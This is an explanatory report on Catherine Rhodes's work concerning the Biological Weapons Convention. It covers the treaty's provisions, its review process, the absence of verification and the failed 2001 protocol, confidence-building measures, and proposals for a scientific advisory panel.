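# Catherine Rhodes on the Biological Weapons Convention and its review process

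## The Biological Weapons Convention and Rhodes's work on it

Catherine Rhodes is a scholar of international relations who has written since 2007 on how states govern biotechnology. She directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2019 to 2021. Some of her writing concerns the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC or BTWC in diplomatic papers), the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

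The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons, so states could still lawfully develop and stockpile them. The Convention bans developing and stockpiling these weapons.

Almost every country has joined the convention. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the number of states parties (countries bound by the treaty) as 189. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Some sources give 190, including *Biological weapons and health security threats* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but the UN's own count is safer to use.

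### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, states parties undertake never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin if its type or quantity has no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems meant for using such agents in war or for other hostile ends.

Under Article I, whether a germ may be held depends on the purpose, not on a list of forbidden germs. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may lawfully keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government is in breach if it grows the same bacterium by the tonne and can point to no medical or protective need for so much.

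Defining the ban by purpose rather than by a list of agents allows it to cover new scientific developments without amendment. The ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the 1972 wording would apply to a toxin that chemists learn to synthesise next year. A list would have needed constant revision, and anything missing from it would have looked permitted. The drawback is that purpose is hard to observe. Fermenters are what people in the field call dual use, because they can make vaccines or weapons, and the Convention has no inspectors to check how they are used.

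Six other articles matter for what follows. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN's web page on the treaty, has summaries of them that come down to this:

- **Article III:** no state party may transfer biological weapons to anyone, or help or encourage anyone to acquire them.
- **Article IV:** each state party must take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and wherever else it has control.
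- **Article V:** states parties must consult one another and cooperate to solve problems that arise under the treaty.
- **Article VI:** a state party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and all must cooperate if the Council does so.
- **Article X:** states parties must facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it.
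- **Article XII:** states parties meet in Geneva every five years to review how the Convention is working, and the review has to take new science and technology into account.

Articles III and X can conflict. If a government refuses to export a fermenter, it can cite its duty under Article III not to assist a weapons programme, while the would-be buyer can cite the right to peaceful exchange under Article X. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, describes the dispute in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) as perhaps the most challenging issue now under negotiation. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, but exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. Both sides have held their positions for decades.

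Article IV leaves much to each government. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to set up a national authority to oversee compliance at home, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. In 2006 its states parties only encouraged each other to name a contact point.

### How the review cycle works

All collective work by the states parties runs in cycles that start and end with a review conference. The conferences are meant to be five years apart, but the gap is sometimes longer. The Eighth Review Conference met in 2016, and the Ninth met from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Before and during each conference, governments submit reports on their compliance and on what they have done under particular articles. Delegations then debate what the treaty requires in present conditions.

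If the states parties agree, the conference adopts a final document, which normally includes a final declaration setting out how they now understand each article. These declarations serve much of the purpose that amendments serve in other treaties. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect only once a majority of states parties has accepted it, and then only for those that accept. A declaration records a shared reading of the text without changing it. For example, Article I does not mention *use* of biological weapons, but the states parties reaffirmed at the 1996 review conference that use is a violation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the treaty. The yearly reports known as confidence-building measures, which are politically expected but not legally required, also began as a review conference decision, in 1986.

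Each review conference also decides what meetings will take place before the next one. These meetings are called the intersessional process, and their format changes. In 2018, for example, expert meetings in August fed into an annual meeting of all states parties in December. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat, describes the current arrangement, which dates from 2022, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. A three-day Meeting of States Parties every December from 2023 to 2026 handles money, membership and organisation. The Ninth Review Conference also created a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all states parties and has fifteen days of substantive meetings a year. Its seven topics include compliance and verification,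 scientific developments, and cooperation under Article X.

The Working Group can only make recommendations. Its report goes to the next review conference, or to a special conference if states parties request one, and that conference makes the decisions. This makes the cycle slow, which matters for a treaty about biotechnology. In August 2026 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, told delegates that unless the Tenth Review Conference could put parts of the report into effect at once, those parts might have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032.

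The convention has a tiny secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. States parties created it in 2006 and have had to renew its mandate at every review conference since. In 2022 they decided to enlarge it from three staff members to four. It sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the states parties pay for all of it. The unit services meetings, collects the yearly reports, helps governments that want to join or to write the necessary laws, and runs a database that matches requests for assistance with offers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a full international organisation for comparable work. UNODA's estimates of what the remaining states outside the convention would owe if they joined give an idea of the budget: $64 for Chad, $21 for Eritrea and $11,922 for Israel.

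The states parties decide by consensus at every stage, which means that a proposal passes when no delegation objects. According to Guthrie, consensus works as long as every delegation thinks the good in a text outweighs the bad, and Meyer has described the result as something nobody likes but everyone can live with. Any of the 189 governments can therefore block a decision, even a minor one. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), delegates in December 2025 could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure. The meeting had three days available but held its last session on the first day.

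The same rule applies to the Working Group's draft report, which is a longer text. The secretariat calculated that by the end of August 2026 delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of it, either formally or in informal talks. This agreement is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, despite broad support from the vast majority. In August, the United States, India and others also held out on particular paragraphs. The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the UN secretary-general had appealed to delegates to reach consensus on the report that week.

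The Tenth Review Conference, which would receive that report, is due in 2027. The Meeting of States Parties on 14–16 December 2026 is to set the conference's dates.

### Rhodes's career and texts

The Project to Strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, run by the University of Bradford's disarmament research centre, funded Rhodes's doctorate, according to the profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). From 2008 to 2015 Rhodes worked at Manchester University's Institute for Science, Ethics and Innovation on scientists' responsibilities at the global level, how international organisations take scientific advice, and the rules for genetic resources, including pathogens. Rhodes then spent about three years as a project manager at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats on the scale of human extinction, and directed it from 2019 to 2021.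 Rhodes also held a post at the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, and is now an affiliate of both the Centre and the Initiative.

The Cambridge profiles all describe Rhodes's interest in how risk from a technology combines with risk from the way people govern it, or fail to. On that view, a treaty with weak institutions is both an imperfect remedy for the hazard and part of it.

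Rhodes takes part in the treaty's affairs as well as studying them. In a first-person profile for Cambridge Infectious Diseases, a research network at the University of Cambridge, Rhodes describes working in international networks against the misuse of bioscience, "particularly through action to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention", and contributing to studies by national science academies on the security implications of genome editing. It therefore makes sense to read Rhodes's writings as the work of someone who wants the Convention to be stronger.

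Few sources cover Rhodes's work on the treaty itself, and they are of very different kinds. Most of what is known about her views comes from five of them.

The earliest is a book chapter, *Options for a Scientific Advisory Panel for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2007), which Rhodes wrote with Malcolm Dando, a Bradford specialist in biological arms control. Bradford's repository lists it as peer-reviewed. It is the most detailed of the five on a single mechanism of the Convention, a standing panel of experts to advise governments on new research. Because the chapter is co-written, its proposals cannot be attributed to Rhodes alone.

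Rhodes wrote *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010), a 224-page academic book, alone. It is the fullest statement of how Rhodes thinks international rules should fit together, which the book calls coherence. For readers interested in the Convention, the book is limited by its broad scope, since it covers the regulation of biotechnology as a whole and the weapons treaty is one set of rules among many.

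In 2015 Rhodes wrote a teaching chapter for a different audience, life scientists. "The future governance of biotechnology" is chapter 18 of *Preventing Biological Threats* (Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2015), a free guide to biological security funded by the Canadian foreign ministry and the British defence ministry. The chapter's two worked examples come from other regimes, the world animal health organisation and the scientific advisory body of the biodiversity convention. Jez Littlewood wrote the chapter on the Convention's structure and Piers Millett wrote the one on its review of science, so Rhodes's chapter covers governance in general, simplified for teaching. The book is a likely source of confusion between Rhodes and Catherine Jefferson, a different scholar who works on the same subject and wrote chapter 4, on biological weapons as weapons of terror.

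In November 2018 Rhodes gave a podcast interview on governing biotechnology. An interview like this is good evidence of what a person thinks and how strongly, but not of exact wording or a worked-out position, because people don't revise spoken answers as they do written work.

Two further titles appear in the publication list at CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities and social science research centre: a 2007 article with Dando on past, present and future assessments of the biological weapons threat, and a 2014 policy paper, "BTWC: Learning from Alternative Models of Science and Technology Review". The policy paper and the 2007 chapter on an advisory panel suggest fairly clearly that when Rhodes names the Convention in a title, the subject is how governments keep up with science.

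Rhodes has published less on the treaty since 2021. She co-wrote *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* with Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, a chapter about how existential risk researchers can influence policy. Clarissa Rios Rojas, its first author, has since joined the Implementation Support Unit. The Cambridge centre has continued to work on the Convention, but its workshop report is by Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023), and the positions in it are not Rhodes's.

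The latest of the five main texts, *Avoiding Catastrophe from Misuse of Biology* (Rhodes, 2020), is a set of slides posted in March 2020 by British Pugwash, the national branch of a movement of scientists concerned with weapons of mass destruction. It quotes heavily from other sources, including a published definition of global catastrophic biological risks, an appeal to governments to eradicate weapons of mass destruction, and a standard definition of dual-use research of concern. These quotations show what Rhodes wanted her audience to consider, but not necessarily what she agreed with. The lists in the slides are better evidence of her views. One, on global justice, includes the line "Unrealised commitments are destructive of trust", which is close to the complaint that poorer states make about Article X. Another, headed "Responses", begins with strengthening the Convention and names four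 parts of it: the Implementation Support Unit, the science and technology review process, verification, and Article X. Only verification has a question mark after it, which the slide doesn't explain.

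## A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory or a vaccine plant. The negotiators of 1972 left out verification, meaning agreed procedures for checking that states obey a treaty, and later attempts to add it have failed. Guthrie (2025) notes in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* that the convention is the only core treaty on weapons of mass destruction without such a system. Rhodes makes the usual comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 in the 2010 book on biotechnology governance.

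| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Compulsory, covering listed chemicals, the sites that handle them, stockpiles and plans for destroying them | None in the treaty; states are politically expected to send yearly reports |
| Inspections | Routine checks of declarations, plus challenge inspections | None |
| Organisation | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out verification | A secretariat of four, with no power to check anything |
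| Suspected breach | Consultation, then a challenge inspection | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |

Both treaties ban weapons by purpose, so an unlisted chemical can still be an illegal weapon. The chemical treaty also has three lists, called "schedules", of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, which inspectors use to decide where to look. Governments declare what they hold, and the OPCW checks the declarations on site. A confidentiality annex governs how the OPCW classifies what it learns, which matters to firms with trade secrets.

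Chemical and nuclear inspections would be hard to copy for biology. Inspectors at a chemical or nuclear plant can compare what goes in with what comes out, and treat a missing quantity as a clue. As Guthrie points out, this accounting doesn't work for living organisms, because they reproduce and die. A government could grow a large stock from one undeclared vial.

The process for handling suspected breaches is also weak. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the appeal to the Security Council a "political nonstarter". Since 1987, the UN secretary-general has also been able to investigate alleged *use* of chemical or biological weapons without a vote. In 1992, UN teams investigated allegations of chemical weapons use in Mozambique and Azerbaijan and found both false. But this power doesn't cover secret production plants,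 and a country can refuse entry to investigators. In the early 1980s, the accused governments kept UN experts away from alleged attack sites in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and those investigations were inconclusive.

### What Rhodes has written about verification

Rhodes calls the lack of verification "a significant weakness" for two reasons. Peaceful and hostile uses of biological agents can be difficult to tell apart. Arms control also depends on confidence that other states are keeping their word, and without verification, a government that suspects its rivals of cheating may decide to cheat as well.

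Rhodes returns to the subject when assessing whether 37 sets of international rules on biotechnology fit together. One test is whether they have the same strength of force, which depends on factors including legal status, membership, enforcement and verification. The biological and chemical weapons treaties are both legally binding, and in March 2010 they had 163 and 188 parties respectively. They differ most in verification. Rhodes describes the chemical treaty's provisions as very strong and detailed, and says the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of them results in "a comparative weakness". Rhodes's outline of the two texts also shows that only the chemical treaty has an article setting up its institutions.

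Rhodes doesn't explain in these passages why the attempt to add a verification protocol failed, or what kind of checks would work.

On verification, the 2020 slides add only a question mark. Rhodes lists ways to strengthen the Convention and puts the mark after "Verification" and no other item. It could express doubt that verification is feasible or that governments would agree to it, or it could be a prompt for discussion. Another slide includes a complaint that no multilateral agency exists to prevent and verify biological weapons, but the passage reads like a quotation and may not be Rhodes's own view. No fuller statement by Rhodes on verification has turned up, and no statement of any kind on confidence-building measures has.

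### How the protocol failed

The attempt that Rhodes mentions began with a technical study by VEREX, a group of government experts that examined in 1992 and 1993 whether anyone could monitor compliance with the Convention. The group identified 21 possible measures, some on site and some remote, and concluded that combining declarations with inspections could raise confidence and deter violations. Guthrie notes that nobody has examined the science as thoroughly since.

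In September 1994 the states parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to turn such ideas into an agreement. It worked from 1995 to 2001, and from July 1997 it negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty on compliance. In April 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. Governments would declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites they could most easily turn to weapons work, and inspectors would visit some of these sites, picked at random, to check the declarations. The text also included procedures for asking questions about a declaration. A state could trigger a short-notice investigation of an alleged attack or of a suspect facility, whether declared or not.

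Most delegations were willing to negotiate on that basis, but the new Bush administration reviewed the text, found 37 serious problems with it, and withdrew from the talks on 25 July 2001.

The United States argued that the traditional approach to arms control, with declarations and inspections, doesn't suit biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology, US officials said the protocol would fail to catch violators and so create a false sense of security. They also said it would burden American drug and biotechnology companies and could expose biodefence secrets. The first objection is the strongest. If a weapons programme can hide inside an ordinary vaccine plant, a visit that finds nothing proves little, and other governments may relax when they shouldn't.

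Other delegations conceded that the protocol was flawed but thought it struck a reasonable balance between making inspections intrusive enough to be useful and protecting commercial and military secrets. Supporters of binding checks also point out that a government that turns investigators away today breaks no rule and faces few consequences, whereas refusal under a binding treaty would itself be a violation and could lead to sanctions. Guthrie also argues that the prospect of routine visits gives governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

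Neither side believed that inspectors would catch every cheat, but they disagreed about whether partial checks are better than none. The answer depends on how much confidence a government wants and what it will give up for it. The American case against the protocol was stronger than the case for the American alternative. At the review conference in November 2001, John Bolton, who led the US delegation, accused Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan of pursuing biological weapons. He declared the protocol "dead" and proposed nine voluntary measures. Most of them relied on national laws, such as making it a crime to possess biological weapons, which are little threat to a government running a secret programme because it enforces them itself.

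On the last day the United States insisted on ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which many delegations had treated as untouchable. Tóth suspended the conference for a year to save it from complete failure.

Accounts differ on how far the United States was to blame. Guthrie recalls that several delegates wanted to carry on without it, but that the consensus rule stopped them. *Issues in Science and Technology* reported that the other countries considered the idea and quickly rejected it. Meyer, the Working Group's present chair, was on Brazil's delegation at the time and remembers wide disagreement on many fundamental points of the text. The American withdrawal ended the talks, but it's far from certain that they would otherwise have succeeded.

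### Confidence-building measures

The states parties do have a system of yearly reports, which they began in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each government sends the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva a set of forms about relevant activities and facilities, including biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, past weapons work and unusual outbreaks of disease. The government decides whether to make its forms public or let only other states parties see them. The forms last changed in 2011.

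From 1987 to 1995, only 70 of the then 139 members submitted any returns, and only 11 did so every year. The annual total first passed one hundred in 2023, with 106 returns, then rose to 113 in 2024 and 117 by 9 December 2025, about 62 per cent of the 189 states parties. The improvement is bigger than it looks, because the 70 includes every state that reported even once in nine years, while the 117 covers a single year.

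More than a third of members still don't report, which doesn't in itself imply guilt. Bhutan told the Working Group in August 2025 that the main obstacle for smaller states was a lack of resources, not of political will, and other delegations agreed. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a newcomer submits only the forms it has information for. Governments also disagree about whether they have to report. Some regard reporting as voluntary, others think a political commitment carries some obligation, and a few would like to make reporting compulsory.

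The reports are modestly useful. They give other governments something specific to ask about. Compiling one also forces ministries that rarely talk to each other to find out which laboratories their country has, and sometimes reveals gaps in the country's laws.

The returns can't establish whether a state is complying. Guthrie says it is broadly agreed that they aren't detailed enough for that. Nobody has the job of checking them on the ground, and a complete and honest return can look just like one that leaves out a weapons laboratory. More detailed forms would help a little, but they would take more work, so fewer states might send them. The Working Group has spent a good deal of time on this trade-off. Russia, for example, wants the forms to cover military biomedical work that states carry out in other countries.

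### The Working Group since 2022

Verification was off the agenda for two decades. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, said its main achievement was "to break a 21-year-old deadlock" by setting up the Working Group. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's task was to work out and recommend "specific and effective measures", some of which could be legally binding. The conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025.

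The group's main proposal on verification is to create a new open-ended working group, which any state party could join. It would meet for 20 days a year to study measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". The secretariat first estimated its cost at about $600,000 a year, or roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget, and inspections themselves would cost far more.

Guthrie expects the 2027 review conference to approve the study and the next one, five years later, to consider the results. With luck, real negotiations would follow. He estimates that a new organisation for the Convention would take a decade or more from the start of negotiations. On that timeline, the first inspectors would start work sometime in the 2040s, assuming nobody blocks any of the steps.

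Delegations have already blocked progress. In December 2024 the group was close to calling a special conference to adopt two other proposals, one on scientific advice and one on cooperation, when Russia objected that the group's mandate didn't allow this. At the session of 8–12 December 2025, delegates went through the chair's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and reached the top of page 21. They had agreed on about half the text. On verification, they were still arguing about whether the new group should look only at prohibitions, such as the ban on possessing weapons, or also at duties such as peaceful cooperation. They also disagreed about which outside experts could take part. The group missed its target date, and the chair called an extra session for February.

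Guthrie (2026) wrote that the February session made "modest progress". The August 2026 session went better, though at the start delegations withdrew support in the plenary for wording they had accepted in private. The United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures, so its old unease remained, even though President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in 2025 of plans for "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Guthrie doubted that governments would trust such a system if they couldn't see how it reached its conclusions. India wanted any verification to apply equally to all states. A small group led by the Netherlands then found a compromise by borrowing language from Article I. CBW Events reported that by the last day delegates had agreed almost all the points on what the verification talks should cover. They also finished the section on confidence-building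 measures.

Meyer set aside the question of whether the bodies that follow the Working Group must decide everything by consensus. The answer may matter more than the list of topics. If the new verification group needs unanimity for every conclusion, a single government could halt it, as happened in 2001.

After the August session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that only five negotiating days remained and questioned whether delegations had done enough to finish on time. When the final session opened in December, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

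Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice because it has no counterpart to Article X, so negotiators wouldn't have to balance a mechanism for cooperation against one for scientific advice. But the Protocol bans only use, so checks built on it would mostly begin after an alleged attack.

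## How the Convention follows advances in science

The ban in Article I already covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, but governments still review new science because it can change how well the rest of the treaty works. A new technique might make biological weapons look more useful to a government, or weaken export controls. It might also help health services detect an outbreak, as Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli point out in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

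There is also far more research to follow than before. By their count, the number of countries with authors publishing academic articles on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018, and the number of authors rose from 664 to 14,652.

### From national papers to a final declaration

Article XII tells each review conference to take new science into account, but it doesn't say who should gather the evidence or judge it. The states parties have settled on roughly this procedure:

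1. Before a review conference, any government may send in a paper on the developments it thinks relevant. China, for example, argued in its paper for the BWC Seventh Review Conference in 2011 that dual-use biotechnology made full compliance harder but also spurred governments to improve it.
2. The secretariat adds a background paper of its own. The Implementation Support Unit now has this job.
3. Delegates discuss the papers at the conference. Between conferences they discuss science at whatever meetings the last conference set up.
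4. The conference can record a shared view in its final declaration, if no delegation objects.

Nobody in this chain has the task of reading all the papers and telling governments what they add up to.

The third step has changed several times. From 2012 to 2015, science was a standing item on the agendas of the yearly expert meetings and the meetings of states parties that followed. The 2016 review conference failed to agree on a new programme, and expert meetings resumed only in 2018, when science got a meeting of its own, known as MX2. The pandemic then delayed the next round by a year, to August and September 2021, according to The Trench's *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…*, part of a series on science review under the Convention. There has been no separate expert meeting on science since the 2022 review conference. The Working Group now covers the subject,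 and much of its work on science has gone into designing a review body.

Rhodes described the process in the 2015 teaching chapter for life scientists, while the standing item was still in force. Under that item, governments were considering the good and bad effects of new science on the Convention, possible reforms of the review itself, and ways to encourage responsible research, such as education and codes of conduct. Rhodes records a concern that the reviews were "neither frequent nor comprehensive enough" to inform governments about relevant advances and possible responses. Rhodes doesn't say who raised this concern and doesn't quite endorse it, but then calls for scientists to advise on how often reviews should take place, what evidence they should use and what part scientists should play in them.

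A year later, in April 2016, the Royal Society and the Polish and US science academies made more specific criticisms at a roundtable with participants from 13 countries. IAP, a global network of science academies, summarises the roundtable in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. According to Revill and colleagues, the academies found that governments fixed the topics five years ahead, which made it hard to deal with fast-moving developments. They also found that too much of the input came from non-specialists. It was hard to get invited experts to explain what their subject meant for the Convention, and hard to bring what delegates learned at side events into the formal work. The process also didn't answer the specific questions that governments asked.

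These complaints are more serious than the one about frequency, because the standing item had already made the discussion annual and governments still didn't get answers. More meetings of the same kind would probably have had the same result.

### Synthetic biology under two treaties

The Convention on Biological Diversity, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has a way of putting questions to a scientific body. Rhodes's 2015 chapter shows the steps in an example, simplified from a real case, about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. The chapter doesn't take the same subject through the weapons treaty, but it describes that treaty's review in 2012–2015, so readers can easily compare the two.

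| Stage | Biodiversity treaty (Rhodes's example) | Biological Weapons Convention, 2012–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People notice a new field | Academies, funders, journals and campaign groups ask whether existing rules cover it | The same groups can ask the same question |
| Governments take it up | National representatives raise it at the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body | A government can submit a paper or raise it at an expert meeting |
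| Referral | The Conference asks its scientific body whether this is a "new and emerging issue" | No equivalent |
| Evidence | The secretariat writes background documents, invites comments, revises them and consults again | The Implementation Support Unit can write a background paper, but no rounds of public comment have to follow |
| Advice | The scientific body recommends a decision | No equivalent |
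| Decision | The Conference adopts a revised version, which urges precaution and sets up a technical expert group | Delegates can record any view that nobody opposes |

The important gap in the weapons treaty's process is the lack of a referral. Under the biodiversity treaty, governments put a specific question to a specific body, so the secretariat knew what to research, outsiders knew what to comment on, and the Conference eventually had a draft decision to consider. Under the weapons treaty, delegates could have heard excellent talks on synthetic biology without any proposal following, because nobody was responsible for drafting one.

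The biodiversity process has limits too. Its scientific body, the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice, is open to every member country and consists of government representatives, so politics affects the work well before the final vote. In Rhodes's example, the process ended in a call for caution and more study. A similar process for biological weapons wouldn't settle hard questions quickly. It would also have to answer different questions, since nobody doubts that Article I covers a weapon made with synthetic biology. Governments would want to know whether the field made work on biological weapons easier, and whether their own laws and export controls were still adequate.

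### Horizon scanning

Referral works only for a field that somebody has already noticed. Horizon scanning is a structured way to notice such fields earlier. Experts nominate developments that they think will matter, score them, discuss the scores and score them again. Rhodes and Malcolm Dando are co-authors of two scans of biological engineering in the journal *eLife*.

In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm, Rhodes and colleagues began with 70 possible issues. They cut the list to 20 by asking which were new, which could have global effects and which were still little known outside the field. They then sorted the 20 by how soon each was likely to matter. Most had no direct link to weapons. They included plants with more efficient photosynthesis, human genome editing and vaccines grown in plants.

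One of the longer-term issues does matter for arms control. Many safety and security rules depend on lists of named organisms, and engineered organisms may fit those lists less and less well. The Convention's ban doesn't depend on a list, but the export controls and laboratory rules that governments use to carry it out often do.

Kemp, Adam, Boehm and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, with 38 participants from a wider range of countries. Rhodes was one of many authors this time. The 20 issues they identified ranged from the regulation of genomic data and the influence of philanthropic funders to crops for a changing climate. They also included the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain, which concerns both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties.

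A horizon scan like this ranks the issues that a particular group of people thought worth watching. It doesn't estimate how likely anything is, and a group with different expertise would have produced a different list. A scan can give a scientific body good questions to study, but it is a poor substitute for such a body. The closest provision to such a scan among the general measures on science in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is weak. States parties would be "encouraged to make voluntary use" of horizon scanning, taking national circumstances into account, so each government could run its own scan or none at all. The Implementation Support Unit would also seek the views of a regionally diverse set of experts, within its existing resources.

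### The case for a standing panel

The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, called in April 2006 for an international scientific advisory panel to help the Convention keep pace with the life sciences. According to Pincock's news report in The Scientist, *Call for bioweapons panel*, the society pointed out that the life sciences had no counterpart to the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty's organisation. The society had argued in an earlier paper that members could also give the panel access to scientific expertise in their own countries. In September 2006 it hosted an international workshop to identify the developments that mattered most for the review conference later that year.

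Rhodes and Dando wrote their chapter on a panel at about this time. It comes straight after the Royal Society's account of the workshop in the 2007 book. In *A Web of Prevention?*, the book's introduction, Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) call the chapter "a wider examination of the potential for scientific expert advice" in furthering the Convention. They place such advice within a "web" of measures because they think no single treaty can deal with biological weapons alone. The chapter's title refers to "options" for a panel, but the introduction doesn't list them or give the models Rhodes and Dando compared or the criteria they used. The published summaries therefore show that the two were examining a panel by 2007, but not which design either of them preferred.

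The obvious model was the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which Rhodes also uses for comparison in the 2015 chapter. The board exists because the chemical treaty has inspections. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the treaty's negotiators had agreed to verify parts of the chemical industry as well as the destruction of stockpiles, and they realised that the verification system would need to keep up with chemistry.

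The board has 25 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Their terms rotate, and the membership is informally balanced by region and gender. The board uses temporary working groups for subjects that need more depth. At an August 2026 event described in UNIDIR (2026), speakers from advisory bodies said that openly recording members' disagreements in the report is often more useful than smoothing them over.

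The OPCW's advisory board is an imperfect model for the Biological Weapons Convention. It advises a director-general who runs a large technical organisation and can act on some of the advice. A panel for the Convention would advise governments directly, and they have only a tiny secretariat to follow it up.

### Forty years of proposals

The idea is much older than the Royal Society's call. Revill and colleagues trace it to 1980, when Argentina proposed a periodic evaluation of science. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts, and in 2001 the European Union asked for a scientific advisory panel. In 2006 twelve Latin American states suggested regular meetings of government experts.

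Before the 2011 review conference, governments proposed four ways for the Convention to follow advances in science. India wanted science on the agenda of the annual meetings, while Britain wanted a work stream on it in a new task group. Australia, Japan and New Zealand preferred a working group, and South Africa preferred an open-ended committee, according to SIPRI. The standing agenda item on science of 2012–2015 was closest to India's proposal, which required no new body.

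Russia proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee in 2016. It would have assessed research that could be misused, benefit the Convention, or help countries manage biological risks at home. Britain suggested a group of government experts the same year, and Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed an expert forum in 2019.

By then the principle had wide support, at least among the governments that replied to a UNIDIR survey. UNIDIR contacted all 183 states parties for the 2021 report, and 39 of the 42 that replied called a review mechanism essential or important. The sample isn't representative, since governments that care about the subject were more likely to reply. The survey is more informative about where respondents disagreed. They split over who should take part, with 23 governments favouring limited membership and 12 favouring some form of open membership. Among the Non-Aligned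 Movement and other states, 16 of 17 thought the review should cover international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western group.

The 2022 review conference decided to develop a mechanism to review science and advise the states parties, and asked the Working Group for recommendations. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific bodies worldwide, argued that ad hoc panels and occasional national papers were no longer enough.

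The design that delegates were negotiating in 2026 is a compromise between the two camps in the UNIDIR survey. A Review Group would be open to every state party, and a small Reporting Committee would do more of the technical work. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. Some delegates had wanted annual reports, and others had wanted only the five-yearly review conferences to consider the results. According to CBW Events, they agreed in August that the Review Group would report to governments every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation of the five years' work.

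If it works as planned, this would fill most of the gap in the synthetic biology example, because governments could send it a question and get an answer within a year or so. It could also help with verification. Researchers in Hamburg, for instance, are testing whether an AI model can detect that a factory has swapped its declared bacterial strain for a harmful one, without exposing the company's confidential methods. The Convention currently has no expert body to judge whether such a method is good enough for inspectors to use.

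The panel is still a draft proposal, and it depends on the Working Group's whole report. Russia's objection in December 2024 blocked an earlier chance to create the panel, though Russia had made its own proposal for a scientific committee eight years before.

### Cost, membership and political control

A panel needs staff and meeting time, and the Convention already struggles to fund its existing work. Revill and colleagues found wide agreement that a panel would fail without proper institutional support, and they expected a mix of compulsory and voluntary contributions. Delegates have tried to limit costs, for example by having governments meet informally to fill a vacancy on the Reporting Committee, because a formal meeting costs money. Advice also costs far less than inspections. The source of the money is a harder problem than the amount, because if a few rich countries pay most of it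 voluntarily, other governments may suspect that those countries also choose the topics.

Membership is more divisive. A small committee of specialists can examine a technical question properly, but governments without a seat may not trust its answer. An open meeting gives every government a seat but tends to fill up with diplomats, which was one of the faults of the old expert meetings. The two-part design is a reasonable response, but it only shifts the problem to the open group. The committee's findings would reach governments through that group, so much depends on how freely it can change them.

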